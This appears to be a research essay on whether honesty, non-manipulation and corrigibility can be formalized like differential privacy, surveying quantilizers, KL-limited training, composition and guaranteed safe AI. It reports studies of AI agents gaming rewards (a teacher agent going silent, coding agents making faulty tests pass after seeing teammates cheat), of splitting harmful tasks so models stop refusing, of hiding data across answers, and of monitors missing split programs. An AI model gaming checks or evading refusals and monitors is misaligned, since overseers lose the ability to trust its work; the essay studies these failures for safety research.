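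### Twenty messages instead of one

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers with R = 10, and the reference's risk is one in a billion per answer. If each harm is contained in a single output, the bounds for the individual answers add up, so the chance that at least one answer is harmful is at most 1,000 × 10 × 10^−9, or one in 100,000.

Manipulation over a long conversation is different because each message may be harmless by itself. Suppose a reference assistant chooses at random between a warm and a cool tone for each message. A system with R = 2 can be warm whenever Ruth talks about buying the hearing aid and cool whenever she hesitates, since each message is still at most twice as likely as it would be from the reference. Over 20 messages, the system follows this pattern every time, while the reference would match it by chance in about one in 2^20 conversations, or roughly one in a million.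 In general, a harm spread over T outputs can be up to R^T times as likely as it would be from the reference.

Hidden information can also accumulate across answers. The card number takes 67 bits, so 17 answers with 4 hidden bits each are enough to convey it. Kalai and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to one prompt at a time and doesn't cover harms that arise from several interactions.

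Applying the limit to the whole conversation instead leaves little room for each message to differ from the reference. If R is 100 for 20 messages, each message can be, on average, only about 1.26 times as likely as under the reference. For 1,000 messages, the figure is 1.005. A system that close to its reference can hardly do better than it. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the best policy. It assumes that the hidden harm is a sum of penalties for individual steps, which suits a series of separate lies better than a gradual change in Ruth's mood.

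A language model writes even a single answer as a sequence of tokens. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses this to keep a chatbot on its topic. The reference is a small "guide" model trained only on texts about that topic. The system releases an answer only if its probability under the chatbot is at most 2^(kN) times its probability under the guide, where N is the number of tokens and k sets the strictness. The guide's probability doesn't depend on the user's prompt, so the guarantee holds for every prompt, including those designed to get around the chatbot's rules.

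Suppose k is 2, which allows a factor of 4 per token, and the system draws only one answer. If the guide gives each token of a particular 20-token off-topic answer a probability of 0.01, no prompt can produce that answer with a probability above 0.04^20, or about 10^−28. But there are a huge number of off-topic answers. For all of them together, the factor is 4^20, about a trillion, so the bound is informative only if the guide goes off topic less than once in a trillion answers. Emde and colleagues can't calculate the guide's total probability of going off topic, so they check the bound on samples of off-topic text.

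### A reference that only imitates people

A reference model trained to imitate trusted people may be less trustworthy than they are. Suppose the charity's staff would never threaten a donor. Their letters can't prove that, so a model trained on them might give threats a probability of one in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then write a threat once in 100 letters. This would be within its limit relative to the model, but no finite R would hold relative to the staff, because their probability of writing a threat is zero.

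*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result about a method developers use to train language models, in which they reward a model for good answers but limit its KL divergence from an imitative base model. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, so this limit is looser than R, which applies to every output.

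The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns some probability to every computable explanation of the staff's behaviour, and more to those with shorter descriptions. One explanation is that the staff write normal letters until the charity's first appeal in Finnish, and from then on write whatever raises the most money. No past letter contradicts this, because the charity has never appealed in Finnish, so the imitator must give it some probability. When the first Finnish appeal comes, a system trained to raise money can adopt that behaviour with only a small, one-time increase in its divergence from the imitator. The size of the increase depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the event and the goal, not on how long the behaviour lasts.

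More training data would help very little. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive a simulated student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When the agent's total divergence from Mixtral could reach 20 nats (units of the natural logarithm), it learned to say nothing, and the student also fell silent. With a limit of 10 nats, it also moved towards silence. At that limit, the agent's behaviour can typically be about 22,000 times as likely under the agent as under Mixtral, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real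 conversations has such a silent teacher. Another language model preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the agent's in about 85 per cent of comparisons at 10 nats and 89 per cent at 20.

The agent used much of its total divergence limit when it switched to silence, and staying silent then added almost no divergence. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was at least as common. Developers who monitor only the average divergence per token could therefore miss the switch.

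Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If one of the plausible explanations is correct, a system that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the people being imitated. Requests for help also become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so they couldn't test it.

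### Using a record of past harm

Developers can get a less pessimistic bound if they can measure harm. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a record of what a safe system did and how much harm each action caused. They use this record to set a limit on how much more likely a new system can be to take any given action than the safe system.

Suppose 10 of a safe system's 1,000 recorded medical answers were false. If a new system may make any answer up to 50 times as likely, the general bound on its rate of false answers is 50 per cent. But if it is only half as likely as the safe system to give each of those 10 answers, the rate estimated from the record is 0.5 per cent. Prinster and colleagues look for the loosest such limit at which the estimated risk, plus a margin for error, stays within the user's tolerance. They prove that this controls the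 expected risk even with limited data, provided that conditions haven't changed since the safe system made the record and that the choice of limit doesn't depend too heavily on any one entry. When they used the method to design biological molecules, a moderate limit even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer attempts on infeasible designs.

The method requires someone to score the harm in every recorded case. A doctor can mark false medical claims, but applying the method to manipulation would mean deciding which of 1,000 past conversations were manipulative.

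## Which of these definitions survive combination and further processing?

Nobody controls whether people shorten a chatbot's answer, feed it to another program or combine it with answers from elsewhere. A proof of differential privacy covers these uses in advance through its rules for post-processing and composition. Most of the other definitions lack at least one of those rules.

### A fixed lie

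Suppose an assistant describes a used car honestly, including its slipping gearbox. A second program receives the description, discards it and prints "The gearbox works perfectly", as it would for any car. The final output is a lie, although the assistant did nothing wrong.

Privacy survives this step because a fixed text reveals nothing about anyone's data. The output is the same text with probability 1 for every dataset, so it satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.

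Suppose a property survives arbitrary post-processing and at least one system has it. If an added program discards that system's output and prints a fixed text instead, the result must still have the property, whatever the text is. So such a property can survive arbitrary post-processing only if every fixed output satisfies it. Honesty fails this test because the fixed text could be a lie. Corrigibility fails because the added program could replace every action with "disable the off switch".

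A system that always gives the same output satisfies both noninterference and individual fairness. For example, a screen that always shows the same picture leaks nothing, and a bank that rejects every applicant treats similar applicants alike.

Limits relative to a trusted reference, such as near access-freeness, formally survive further processing but can stop protecting anything. Suppose a program added after the model prints a page from a protected novel. If the same program is added to the safe reference model, both print the page every time, so the inequality still holds. But the reference model is no longer safe, so meeting the limit no longer prevents copying.

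One could instead require that a speaker's answers not depend on the speaker's interests. A travel app that sells insurance would have to give the same forecasts whether or not it earned a commission. This requirement survives post-processing by any program that has no access to the speaker's interests. But any fixed output meets it, so an app could tell everyone that every flight will be late, as long as it would do so without the commission. The requirement ensures impartiality but not truthfulness. Bengio and colleagues' definition of an honest predictor requires both, since the answers must also approximate the Bayesian posterior, but only the impartiality requirement can survive arbitrary processing.

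### Choosing which steps to allow

A weaker guarantee could cover only certain kinds of processing. Valid deduction preserves truth, but the result can still mislead by leaving something out, as when someone deduces "both tyres are new" from "both tyres are new, but they don't match". Omnipredictors also have a limited guarantee. A traveller can safely use the forecasts to make insurance decisions under any loss function in the collection, but the guarantee doesn't cover rounding all the forecasts down to zero.

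Whoever approves processing steps has to consider every chain of them, not just each step alone. Suppose one program moves qualifications into footnotes, and another deletes footnotes so that a text fits on a phone. The first program keeps all the information, and the second doesn't change a text that has no footnotes. But running the first and then the second turns "both tyres are new, but they don't match" into "both tyres are new".

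*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that any dangerous program can be split into a chain of two programs, neither of which behaves like the original. The first program disguises a number by doubling it and adding an odd number, and the second reverses the disguise and does what the dangerous program would have done. The second program still contains everything dangerous, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. That program counts as harmless only because the paper's definition of danger requires identical behaviour on every input.

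In a more worrying experiment they cite, Kothamasu and colleagues split harmful tasks into harmless-looking parts and gave each part to a separate session. Models refused 88.3 to 96.4 per cent of the complete tasks but only 5.5 to 16.6 per cent of the divided ones.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

Composition can fail even when the systems never interact. Suppose one app gives an outbound flight a 50 per cent chance of being late and another gives the return flight the same chance. Unpredictable weather delays either both flights or neither. Each app passes every efficient test of its own forecasts, but a traveller who multiplies the two numbers will expect both flights to be late 25 per cent of the time instead of the actual 50 per cent. Outcome indistinguishability for each forecast therefore doesn't guarantee it for the pair.

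Cen and Shah's feed audit has a similar weakness. With 30 posts per feed, a gap of 0.5 in average political slant passes because the limit is about 0.67. If two platforms each have that gap, pooling their posts gives 60 per user and lowers the limit to about 0.47, so the combined feeds fail.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general theorem that two agents can sometimes reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and a rule that u₁ and u₂ together unlock f. For instance, u₁ might be reading patients' records, u₂ posting on a public website, and f publishing someone's diagnosis, which is forbidden. Neither an agent with only u₁ nor one with only u₂ can publish the diagnosis, but the two together can.

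Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. He offers the theorem as a warning to developers who check components separately and then connect them. In a sample of 900 recorded tasks, 42.6 per cent involved a capability that required several others at once. Such a requirement may be harmless, such as needing a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so the figure doesn't measure danger.

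In this model, an engineer can also work out the smallest dangerous combinations of capabilities in advance, though this may take a lot of computation. A team is then unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of those combinations, which is quick to check.

This remedy doesn't work for honesty. It works in Spera's model because adding a capability there never removes a danger, but adding a statement can make a misleading answer honest. A buyer who hears only "the left tyre is new" and "the right tyre is new" is misled, and adding "they don't match" corrects the false impression. A list of forbidden combinations would wrongly ban all three statements together because they include the misleading pair.

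Corrigibility fits the model somewhat better. If one agent knows an operator's password and another controls the login page, together they may be able to lock her out. But the theorem concerns agents' capabilities rather than their dispositions, which are mostly what corrigibility is about.

### No list of approved agents

Franco and Gershenson's result about groups concerns behaviour. In a small version of their proof, agent A1 sends the number 1 to its partner and stops, and agent A2 does the same with the number 2. Agent B1 runs a dangerous program if it receives a 1, agent B2 does so if it receives a 2, and otherwise both stop. All four agents are safe alone, because B1 and B2 then receive nothing.

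Suppose a regulator wants a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both agents are on it. A1 and B2 are safe together, and so are A2 and B1, so all four must be on the list. But A1 and B1 together run the dangerous program, so no such list can exist.

A more cautious regulator could approve only agents that never run a dangerous program, whatever messages they receive. This would ban B1 and B2, even though they are harmless with most partners. The equivalent rule for corrigibility, that an agent must obey its operator's shutdown request whatever other agents tell it, seems reasonable. The equivalent rule for honesty is too strict, since it would forbid telling a buyer that a new tyre is new.

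Even the cautious rule can miss a dangerous program when agents each run a piece of it. If each agent has its own monitor, no monitor checks more than one piece.

Engineers often handle such problems with contracts, which state what each component guarantees if the others meet their own guarantees. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to groups of learning agents. The guarantees certify the group only if together they imply its safety goal. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) combines guarantees about agents' tools module by module and records what each proof assumes, so if a payment provider changes its access policy, engineers can find the contracts that relied on the old one. Contracts suit requirements such as "never disable the login page", but using them for honesty would first require writing "the buyer is not misled"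 as a formula.

### Safety over many turns

A long conversation combines many outputs of one system. If each turn is safe with probability at least p, regardless of what happened in earlier turns, then k turns are all safe with probability at least p^k. At p = 0.95, this bound is about 60 per cent for 10 turns and 8 per cent for 50. Like the rule for privacy, this gives a guarantee for the whole conversation that can be calculated, but the guarantee soon becomes very weak as turns are added.

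In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) look for assumptions that give a better bound than p^k. Some assumption is necessary because p^k is the exact probability when the turns are independent.

One of their assumptions is that conversations fall into clusters, roughly topics, and seldom move between them. Suppose a turn that stays on topic is safe with probability 0.98, and a turn that changes the topic is safe with probability 0.7. The general rule uses the worst case for every turn, so its bound for 20 turns is 0.7^20, less than one in a thousand. If at most three turns change the topic, the bound is 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or about 24 per cent. This bound still shrinks exponentially with the length of the conversation, but more slowly. The bound also fails against an attacker who can change the topic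 at will.

Liu and colleagues' other assumption is "safety persistence", which requires that each turn, with probability at least β, be safe and keep a certain share of the conversation's distance from unsafe territory. This gives a bound of β^k, which they present as an improvement when β is greater than p. But any turn that meets both requirements is safe, so β can't be greater than p if p is the true worst case, and persistence by itself doesn't improve the bound.

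Liu and colleagues calculated bounds for six older models. For GPT-4o, the bound was 55 per cent for five turns and 32 per cent for ten. When they attacked it with gradually escalating requests, it stayed safe in 78 per cent of five-turn trials and 62 per cent of ten-turn trials. "Safe" meant that a keyword-based detector found no harmful content. The formal guarantee covers only attackers who change at most five characters of an expected message. A bound on honesty would need a test for deception that is applied to the whole conversation, since neither statement about the tyres is deceptive by itself.

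### Cheating that spreads

The bound p^k holds only if each turn is safe regardless of what happened before. A failure rate measured on agents working alone doesn't meet that condition, and it can predict their behavior in a team very poorly.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

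Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Its agents behaved very differently depending on what they saw of their teammates' work:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by an AI that rejected 171 of 172 cheats | 34% |

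In teams that started with an empty record of past work, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. If agents behaved in teams as they do alone, about one agent in a team of 16 would cheat. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team's instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any marks. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30 per cent of agents were cheating when the honest agents had stayed silent, and 12 per cent when they had warned that the test was faulty.

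Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. In another experiment, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat was unmarked.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. When agents started a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70 per cent among those that had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that hadn't. In the large networks, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

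Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was not susceptible and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They measured whether agents obeyed a rule, not whether agents misled anyone, so the results bear more directly on corrigibility than on honesty. Even so, a developer who had certified gpt-5.6-luna on its record working alone would have badly misjudged how it behaved in a team.

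### How cryptographers repaired a definition

Cryptographers had a similar problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Vera is colour-blind, and Paul wants to convince her that two balls have different colours. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Paul tells her whether she swapped them. If he is right 20 times in a row, she can be nearly certain he sees a difference, because guessing would work only about once in a million. Yet she learns nothing else, since she already knew whether she had swapped the balls each time and could have written out the whole conversation herself.

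The formal definition generalizes this idea. For anyone who talks to the prover, there must be a program that, without the prover's help, produces conversations that no efficient test can distinguish from the real ones.

*On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Goldreich and Krawczyk, 1990) proves that under the original definition of zero knowledge, two proofs that each reveal nothing can reveal something when run one after the other. A stronger definition, which lets the listener start with outside information, fixes this. But the paper also proves that even the strongest definitions then known fail when two proofs run at the same time.

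For example, suppose only Paul can solve a certain kind of riddle. He lets each visitor choose whether he solves one of these riddles for her or sets her a new one and tells her his secret if she solves it. In a single session, she can't get the secret. But if she runs two sessions at once, she can ask for a riddle in one, have Paul solve it in the other, and return his answer to get the secret. Two visits in succession wouldn't help her, because Paul sets a new riddle each time. *Lower Bounds for Zero-knowledge on the Internet* adds that some protocols stay secure when sessions run in step but fail when messages from many sessions can arrive in any order.

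*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) gives a definition designed to prevent such failures. It compares a real protocol with an ideal process, in which everyone gives their inputs to a trusted party, who computes the results and hands them out. The real protocol is secure if any damage an attacker can do to it could also be done to the ideal process. This is tested with a distinguisher called the environment, which represents everything outside the protocol, including its users and any other protocols. The environment must be unable to distinguish the real protocol from the ideal process, even though it can exchange messages with the attacker throughout the run.

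Canetti proves that a protocol that passes this test can replace the ideal process inside any larger system without making new kinds of damage possible. This holds even if an attacker coordinates an unlimited number of simultaneous sessions. This test requires a much more demanding proof, because the simulated attacker has to remain indistinguishable from a real one while the environment interacts with it.

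*MAGIQ* (2026) uses this approach for a system that governs AI agents. The approach works well where engineers can write down exactly what a trusted party should do.

For honesty, the trusted party would be an ideal adviser. An assistant would be honest if no environment could distinguish it from that adviser, even an environment that contained other assistants and everything the user had read. This definition would survive combination, but it would guarantee only that the assistant never does worse than the adviser. If the ideal adviser answers each question about the tyres truthfully and volunteers nothing, the buyer is still misled. Someone would have to decide what the adviser should disclose, and the adviser would need to know exactly what the assistant knows. For corrigibility, the ideal process would have to specify what an agent may tell its operator about whether to press the button.

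The main candidates compare with differential privacy as follows on its five useful features:

| Definition | Condition on the algorithm? | Worst case? | Numerical parameter | Composes? | Survives post-processing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Yes | Yes | ε | Yes, ε adds up | Yes |
| Individual fairness | Yes | Yes, for every pair of people | Distances in the metric | No | Yes |
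| Noninterference | Yes | Yes | None | Not always, if systems exchange messages | Yes |
| Limit relative to a trusted reference | Yes | Yes, for every output | R or k | Yes, but the factors multiply | Only if the reference gets the same processing |
| Outcome indistinguishability | Yes | No, an average over a population | ε | No | Only for some decisions |
| Closeness to the Bayesian posterior, with no stake in the answer | Yes, and on its training | Depends on the measure of distance | Distance from the posterior | Not proved | Only the impartiality |
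| Causal definition of deception | Yes | Yes, within the model | None | No | No |
| Listener's regret | No, it scores conversations | No | Regret | No | No |
| Feed audit | Yes | No, only pairs on a list | Rate of false accusations | No | Yes, if both feeds get the same processing |
| Shutdown instructability | Yes | For obedience, but the benefit is an average | None | Only by requiring new agents to obey | No |
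| Nayebi's ranked goals | Yes | Only if the learned scores are accurate everywhere | Probability of failure | Weakly, since the bound grows fast with each round | No |

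## Does privacy escape the dependence on context?

No definition of honesty, non-manipulation or corrigibility so far has all five of the features that make differential privacy useful. This may be because privacy depends less on context. Checking whether a statistics program is differentially private doesn't require knowing what its outputs mean, what its readers believe or who may give it orders. By contrast, the car seller's remark that the car passed its inspection misleads only because of what it means and what the buyer infers from it.

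The best evidence for this explanation is the theorem by Blanc and colleagues, which derives differential privacy from four conditions that don't involve a reader, a meaning or an authority.

### The four conditions

Blanc and colleagues consider rules that give each algorithm a privacy score, where lower is better and a score of at most 1 counts as private. They set conditions for these rules, each of which excludes some absurd ones.

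| Condition | What it requires | What a rule could allow without it |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Shuffling the records, or replacing their values by a fixed scheme before the algorithm sees them, never worsens the score | Publishing the first half of the file, or publishing all of it whenever 60 per cent of the records are identical |
| No wholesale leaks | Nobody can use a private algorithm's output to reconstruct 90 per cent of a file they couldn't have guessed | Publishing everything |
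| Strong composition | The joint score of ℓ algorithms grows like ℓ^c, with c below 1 | Publishing half of the file |
| Scaling | With k times as much data, some algorithm can do the same job with a score about k times lower | Publishing half of the file |

The best known value of c is 1/2, so the privacy loss from 100 analyses is about ten times the loss from one. Differential privacy with δ = 0 doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem leads to the version that allows a small δ.

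The scaling condition prevents a rule from appearing to compose better just because its scores have been transformed. Suppose scores add up, so 100 analyses that score 0.01 each have a joint score of 1. If we replace every score by its square root, each analysis scores 0.1 and the joint score is still 1, which is only ten times the individual score instead of 100 times, although the algorithms are the same. But 100 times as much data now lowers the score only tenfold, which violates the scaling condition.

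An algorithm can satisfy a privacy rule that meets all four conditions without being differentially private. The theorem guarantees only that some differentially private algorithm can do the same statistical task with polynomially more records. That algorithm may need far more computing time.

### How the proof works

The proof uses stable algorithms, whose output probabilities are nearly the same for any two samples from the same population. Earlier work showed how to turn a stable algorithm into a differentially private one, so Blanc and colleagues only have to get from a "private" algorithm to a stable one.

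Suppose an algorithm is unstable, and its output probabilities differ by 0.5 on average between files with no records in common. Take two files of 1,000 records that differ in 100 of them. Replacing 100 records at a time turns one file into a completely different one in ten steps. The output probabilities differ by 0.5 on average between the first and last files, so the average step changes them by at least 0.05. Randomly relabelling the possible records makes all ten steps statistically alike, so the relabelled versions of the two original files also give output probabilities that differ by at least 0.05 on average.

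One such clue reveals little, but an attacker can collect many. Running the algorithm on a file of m records under roughly m log m different relabellings reveals nearly the whole file, so the combined runs are not private. Since no relabelled run has a worse score than the original algorithm, strong composition implies that the original must score at least about 1/m^c. Any algorithm with a lower score is therefore stable.

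More data can produce that lower score. With kn records, the score falls to about 1/k, but it has to be below 1/(kn)^c. If c is 1/2, this requires k to be larger than n, so the new algorithm needs roughly n² records, or a million instead of 1,000. If c were 1, no amount of data would be enough.

### Trying the conditions on honesty and corrigibility

The relabelling condition fails for honesty. Suppose an assistant truthfully reports whether a tyre is new or worn, and then a program starts swapping "new" and "worn" in the data it receives. The assistant's reports reveal exactly as much about the tyres as before, so privacy is unaffected, but every report is now false. Similarly, swapping "stop" and "continue" in a corrigible agent's instructions makes it keep working when its operator tells it to stop.

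A ban on wholesale failure carries over more easily from privacy to the other properties. An assistant that answers nearly every question falsely should fail any measure of honesty, and an agent that always disables its off switch should fail any measure of corrigibility.

Composition is harder, because two statements about tyres together moved the buyer's belief by 40 percentage points, though neither had any effect alone. Scaling has no obvious counterpart, since a larger file hides Alice among more people, but a thousand obedient helpers don't make up for one that ignores the stop button.

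Another list of conditions might still single out a definition of honesty. The theorem is also weaker evidence that privacy is free of context than it first appears, because part of that conclusion is built into the relabelling condition. Blanc and colleagues interpret this condition to mean that leaking information about one user is as bad as leaking it about any other, so a record of someone's shoe size matters as much as a record of someone's diagnosis.

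### Whose data, and how much?

In a census, a person's data is whatever is on their form, but a messaging service has to decide whether to protect each message or each person. Suppose it protects each message with ε = 0.01, and Alice has written 1,000 messages. Changing one message can multiply the probability of an output by up to e^0.01, so changing all of them can multiply it by up to e^10, or about 22,000. The guarantee for Alice as a person is therefore only ε = 10. If ten other people write about her illness, a guarantee of ε for each author gives her only 10ε for that information.

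Cyffers shows how much the reported ε depends on such choices. Suppose 10,000 phones add noise to the updates they send to a server, which combines the updates to train a shared model. If the users don't trust the server, ε might be 10. If they trust it and worry only about people who see the resulting models, the same noise gives an ε of about 0.1, because ε is divided by the square root of the number of phones. Developers can also report a smaller ε by protecting only one fact about each person, such as whether they clicked on an advertisement, and treating the rest of their data as public.

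The privacy guarantee also depends on the period it covers. Apple advertised an ε of 1 for its first system but allowed 16 per day, according to Cyffers. The daily limits add up to 112 over a week.

Cyffers concludes that the real difficulty is estimating privacy risks in context, not choosing ε. This makes ε hard to interpret, but any rigorous measure would have the same problem. Similarly, most people couldn't say how accurate a classifier needs to be for a given task, but researchers still measure accuracy. Cyffers thinks that how neighbouring datasets are defined and what counts as an output deserve more scrutiny than the value of ε. Kearns and Roth, in *Ethical Algorithm Design* (2020), see the balance between privacy and accuracy as a policy decision with no universal answer, and value differential privacy as a language for debating it.

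This is a good defence of differential privacy, but it still leaves privacy dependent on context, because somebody has to take the context into account before the proof begins.

### Appropriate flows

Under contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a flow of information respects privacy if it is appropriate to its context. Cyffers lists five elements that matter: the sender, the person the information is about, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle" (the conditions of sharing, such as consent or a legal duty).

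Suppose Ruth's doctor sends her exact hearing-test result to a specialist. Ruth expects this, but it violates differential privacy for every finite ε. The doctor then sells a table of all patients' results, with added noise, to a hearing-aid company. The table may satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0.1 even though the patients never agreed to the sale. The recipient and the conditions of sharing don't appear in differential privacy's inequality, so it can't show that the first disclosure is appropriate and the second is not.

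Even public information can flow inappropriately. Cyffers gives the example of contact details that someone published in a patent. If a language model memorizes them and they turn up in targeted advertising, that person may feel their privacy has been violated. Cyffers accepts that no privacy measure can fully capture all five elements.

Privacy in the everyday sense therefore depends heavily on context too. Differential privacy formalizes one part of it, which is how much a computation reveals about individuals in a dataset.

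### What somebody still has to decide

For that part of privacy, someone only has to decide what counts as one person's data, what counts as an output and how large ε may be. Whether a program meets the definition is then a mathematical question about the program. A statistics agency can make these decisions once and publish them.

Honesty requires new judgements for each conversation. When told that a car passed its inspection, a mechanic may know that the inspection doesn't cover the gearbox, while a first-time buyer may think it covers everything. A definition of honesty has to account for what the sentence means and what each of them will conclude from it. No single decision made in advance can settle that for everything a chatbot might say.

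Anyone defining non-manipulation has to choose a baseline, and different baselines led to opposite conclusions about Nina's two feeds. The definition also needs a standard of good influence that distinguishes a real flood warning from one forged by a burglar.

Corrigibility requires a legitimate overseer. Suppose two people own the kitchen, and one tells the robot painter to stop while the other tells it to continue. Or a thief steals the owner's phone and takes over the robot. A proof that the robot obeys "the human" is just as valid if the thief fills that role. Differential privacy avoids this problem because it limits what any reader can learn. But the owners can decide once whose commands count, for instance by listing who can authorize a shutdown. Corrigibility is closer to privacy here than honesty is, although being on the list doesn't mean that someone ought to have that power.

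In *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), Kearns and Roth treat privacy as the value with the most mature definition. They consider fairness promising but messier, and include AI safety among the topics nobody has yet formalized convincingly. In the getAbstract interview *When You Talk to People About Fairness, the Conversation Immediately Becomes Political*, Roth calls differential privacy "kind of the right definition". He expects fairness to always have competing definitions, however much researchers learn.

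Suppose 80 per cent of one group of loan applicants would repay, and 50 per cent of another. A bank approves 90 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who wouldn't, in both groups. It makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups, which seems fair. But about 95 per cent of the approved applicants in the first group will repay, compared with 82 per cent in the second, so approval is a stronger sign of repayment in the first group. Unless the bank can predict repayment perfectly, it can't make both error rates and the repayment rate among approved applicants equal across the two groups. Kearns thinks the people with a stake in each use have to choose which kind of fairness they want, and computer scientists can then build it in.

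Deception already has competing definitions too. The causal definition and the one based on the listener's regret gave opposite verdicts on the war game.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches for writing down the relevant context. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification within the model.

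*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) sets out the current plans of a British government programme that funds this kind of work. One possible specification limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system did nothing. For example, if a power grid has a 1 per cent chance of a blackout this winter without the system, the specification might allow at most 1.1 per cent with it. This kind of specification suits power grids because engineers can model them well and agree on what a blackout is.

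Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that such guarantees depend on the chosen specification and world model, and that an accurate model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. For example, helping a drug company improve how a protein binds may be harmless today but could become dangerous if a new pathogen appears that relies on similar binding.

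*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) adds that any formal description of the world is itself a model, so a proof can't show that the model includes everything important unless people explicitly limit both the world and the goals the proof has to cover. The specification can also be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications tend to be grammatically correct but often get the meaning wrong.

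Ammann had already answered an earlier form of this criticism. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds complained that a world model and a specification only move the problem around. Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, points out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that Guaranteed Safe AI states them openly so that people can check them. The model also doesn't have to be exact. If it only bounds a temperature below 50, a proof that covers every value below 50 also covers the real temperature. After deployment, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup system if they disagree.

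In a comment on that reply, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. This objection seems mistaken, because when a guarantee depends on a model, people have good reason to keep checking the model.

Ammann's answer is more convincing for power grids than for people. Another commenter asked how anyone could build such a cautious model of human psychology. It would have to include every way a person might react to a sentence. Ammann accepts that formal safety specifications for natural language seem intractable, and doesn't propose the approach for chatbots. Similarly, the proofs in *Containment Verification* (2026) cover the actions an agent takes through a controlled interface, but not whether the agent is truthful or manipulative.

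The approach suits part of corrigibility better. Ammann describes a design that pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious backup. At each step, a checker predicts whether the backup could still bring the system to safety if the advanced controller stayed in charge for two more steps. If not, the backup takes over. The proof has to cover only a short period ahead and doesn't depend on the advanced controller's goals. But somebody has to define which situations are safe, and the design doesn't stop the controller from misleading people.

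According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme cancelled its plan to fund specialized AI systems because general ones were improving faster than expected. It now focuses on tools for producing and checking proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also plans to research how the people affected by a system can help decide which risks its specification allows.
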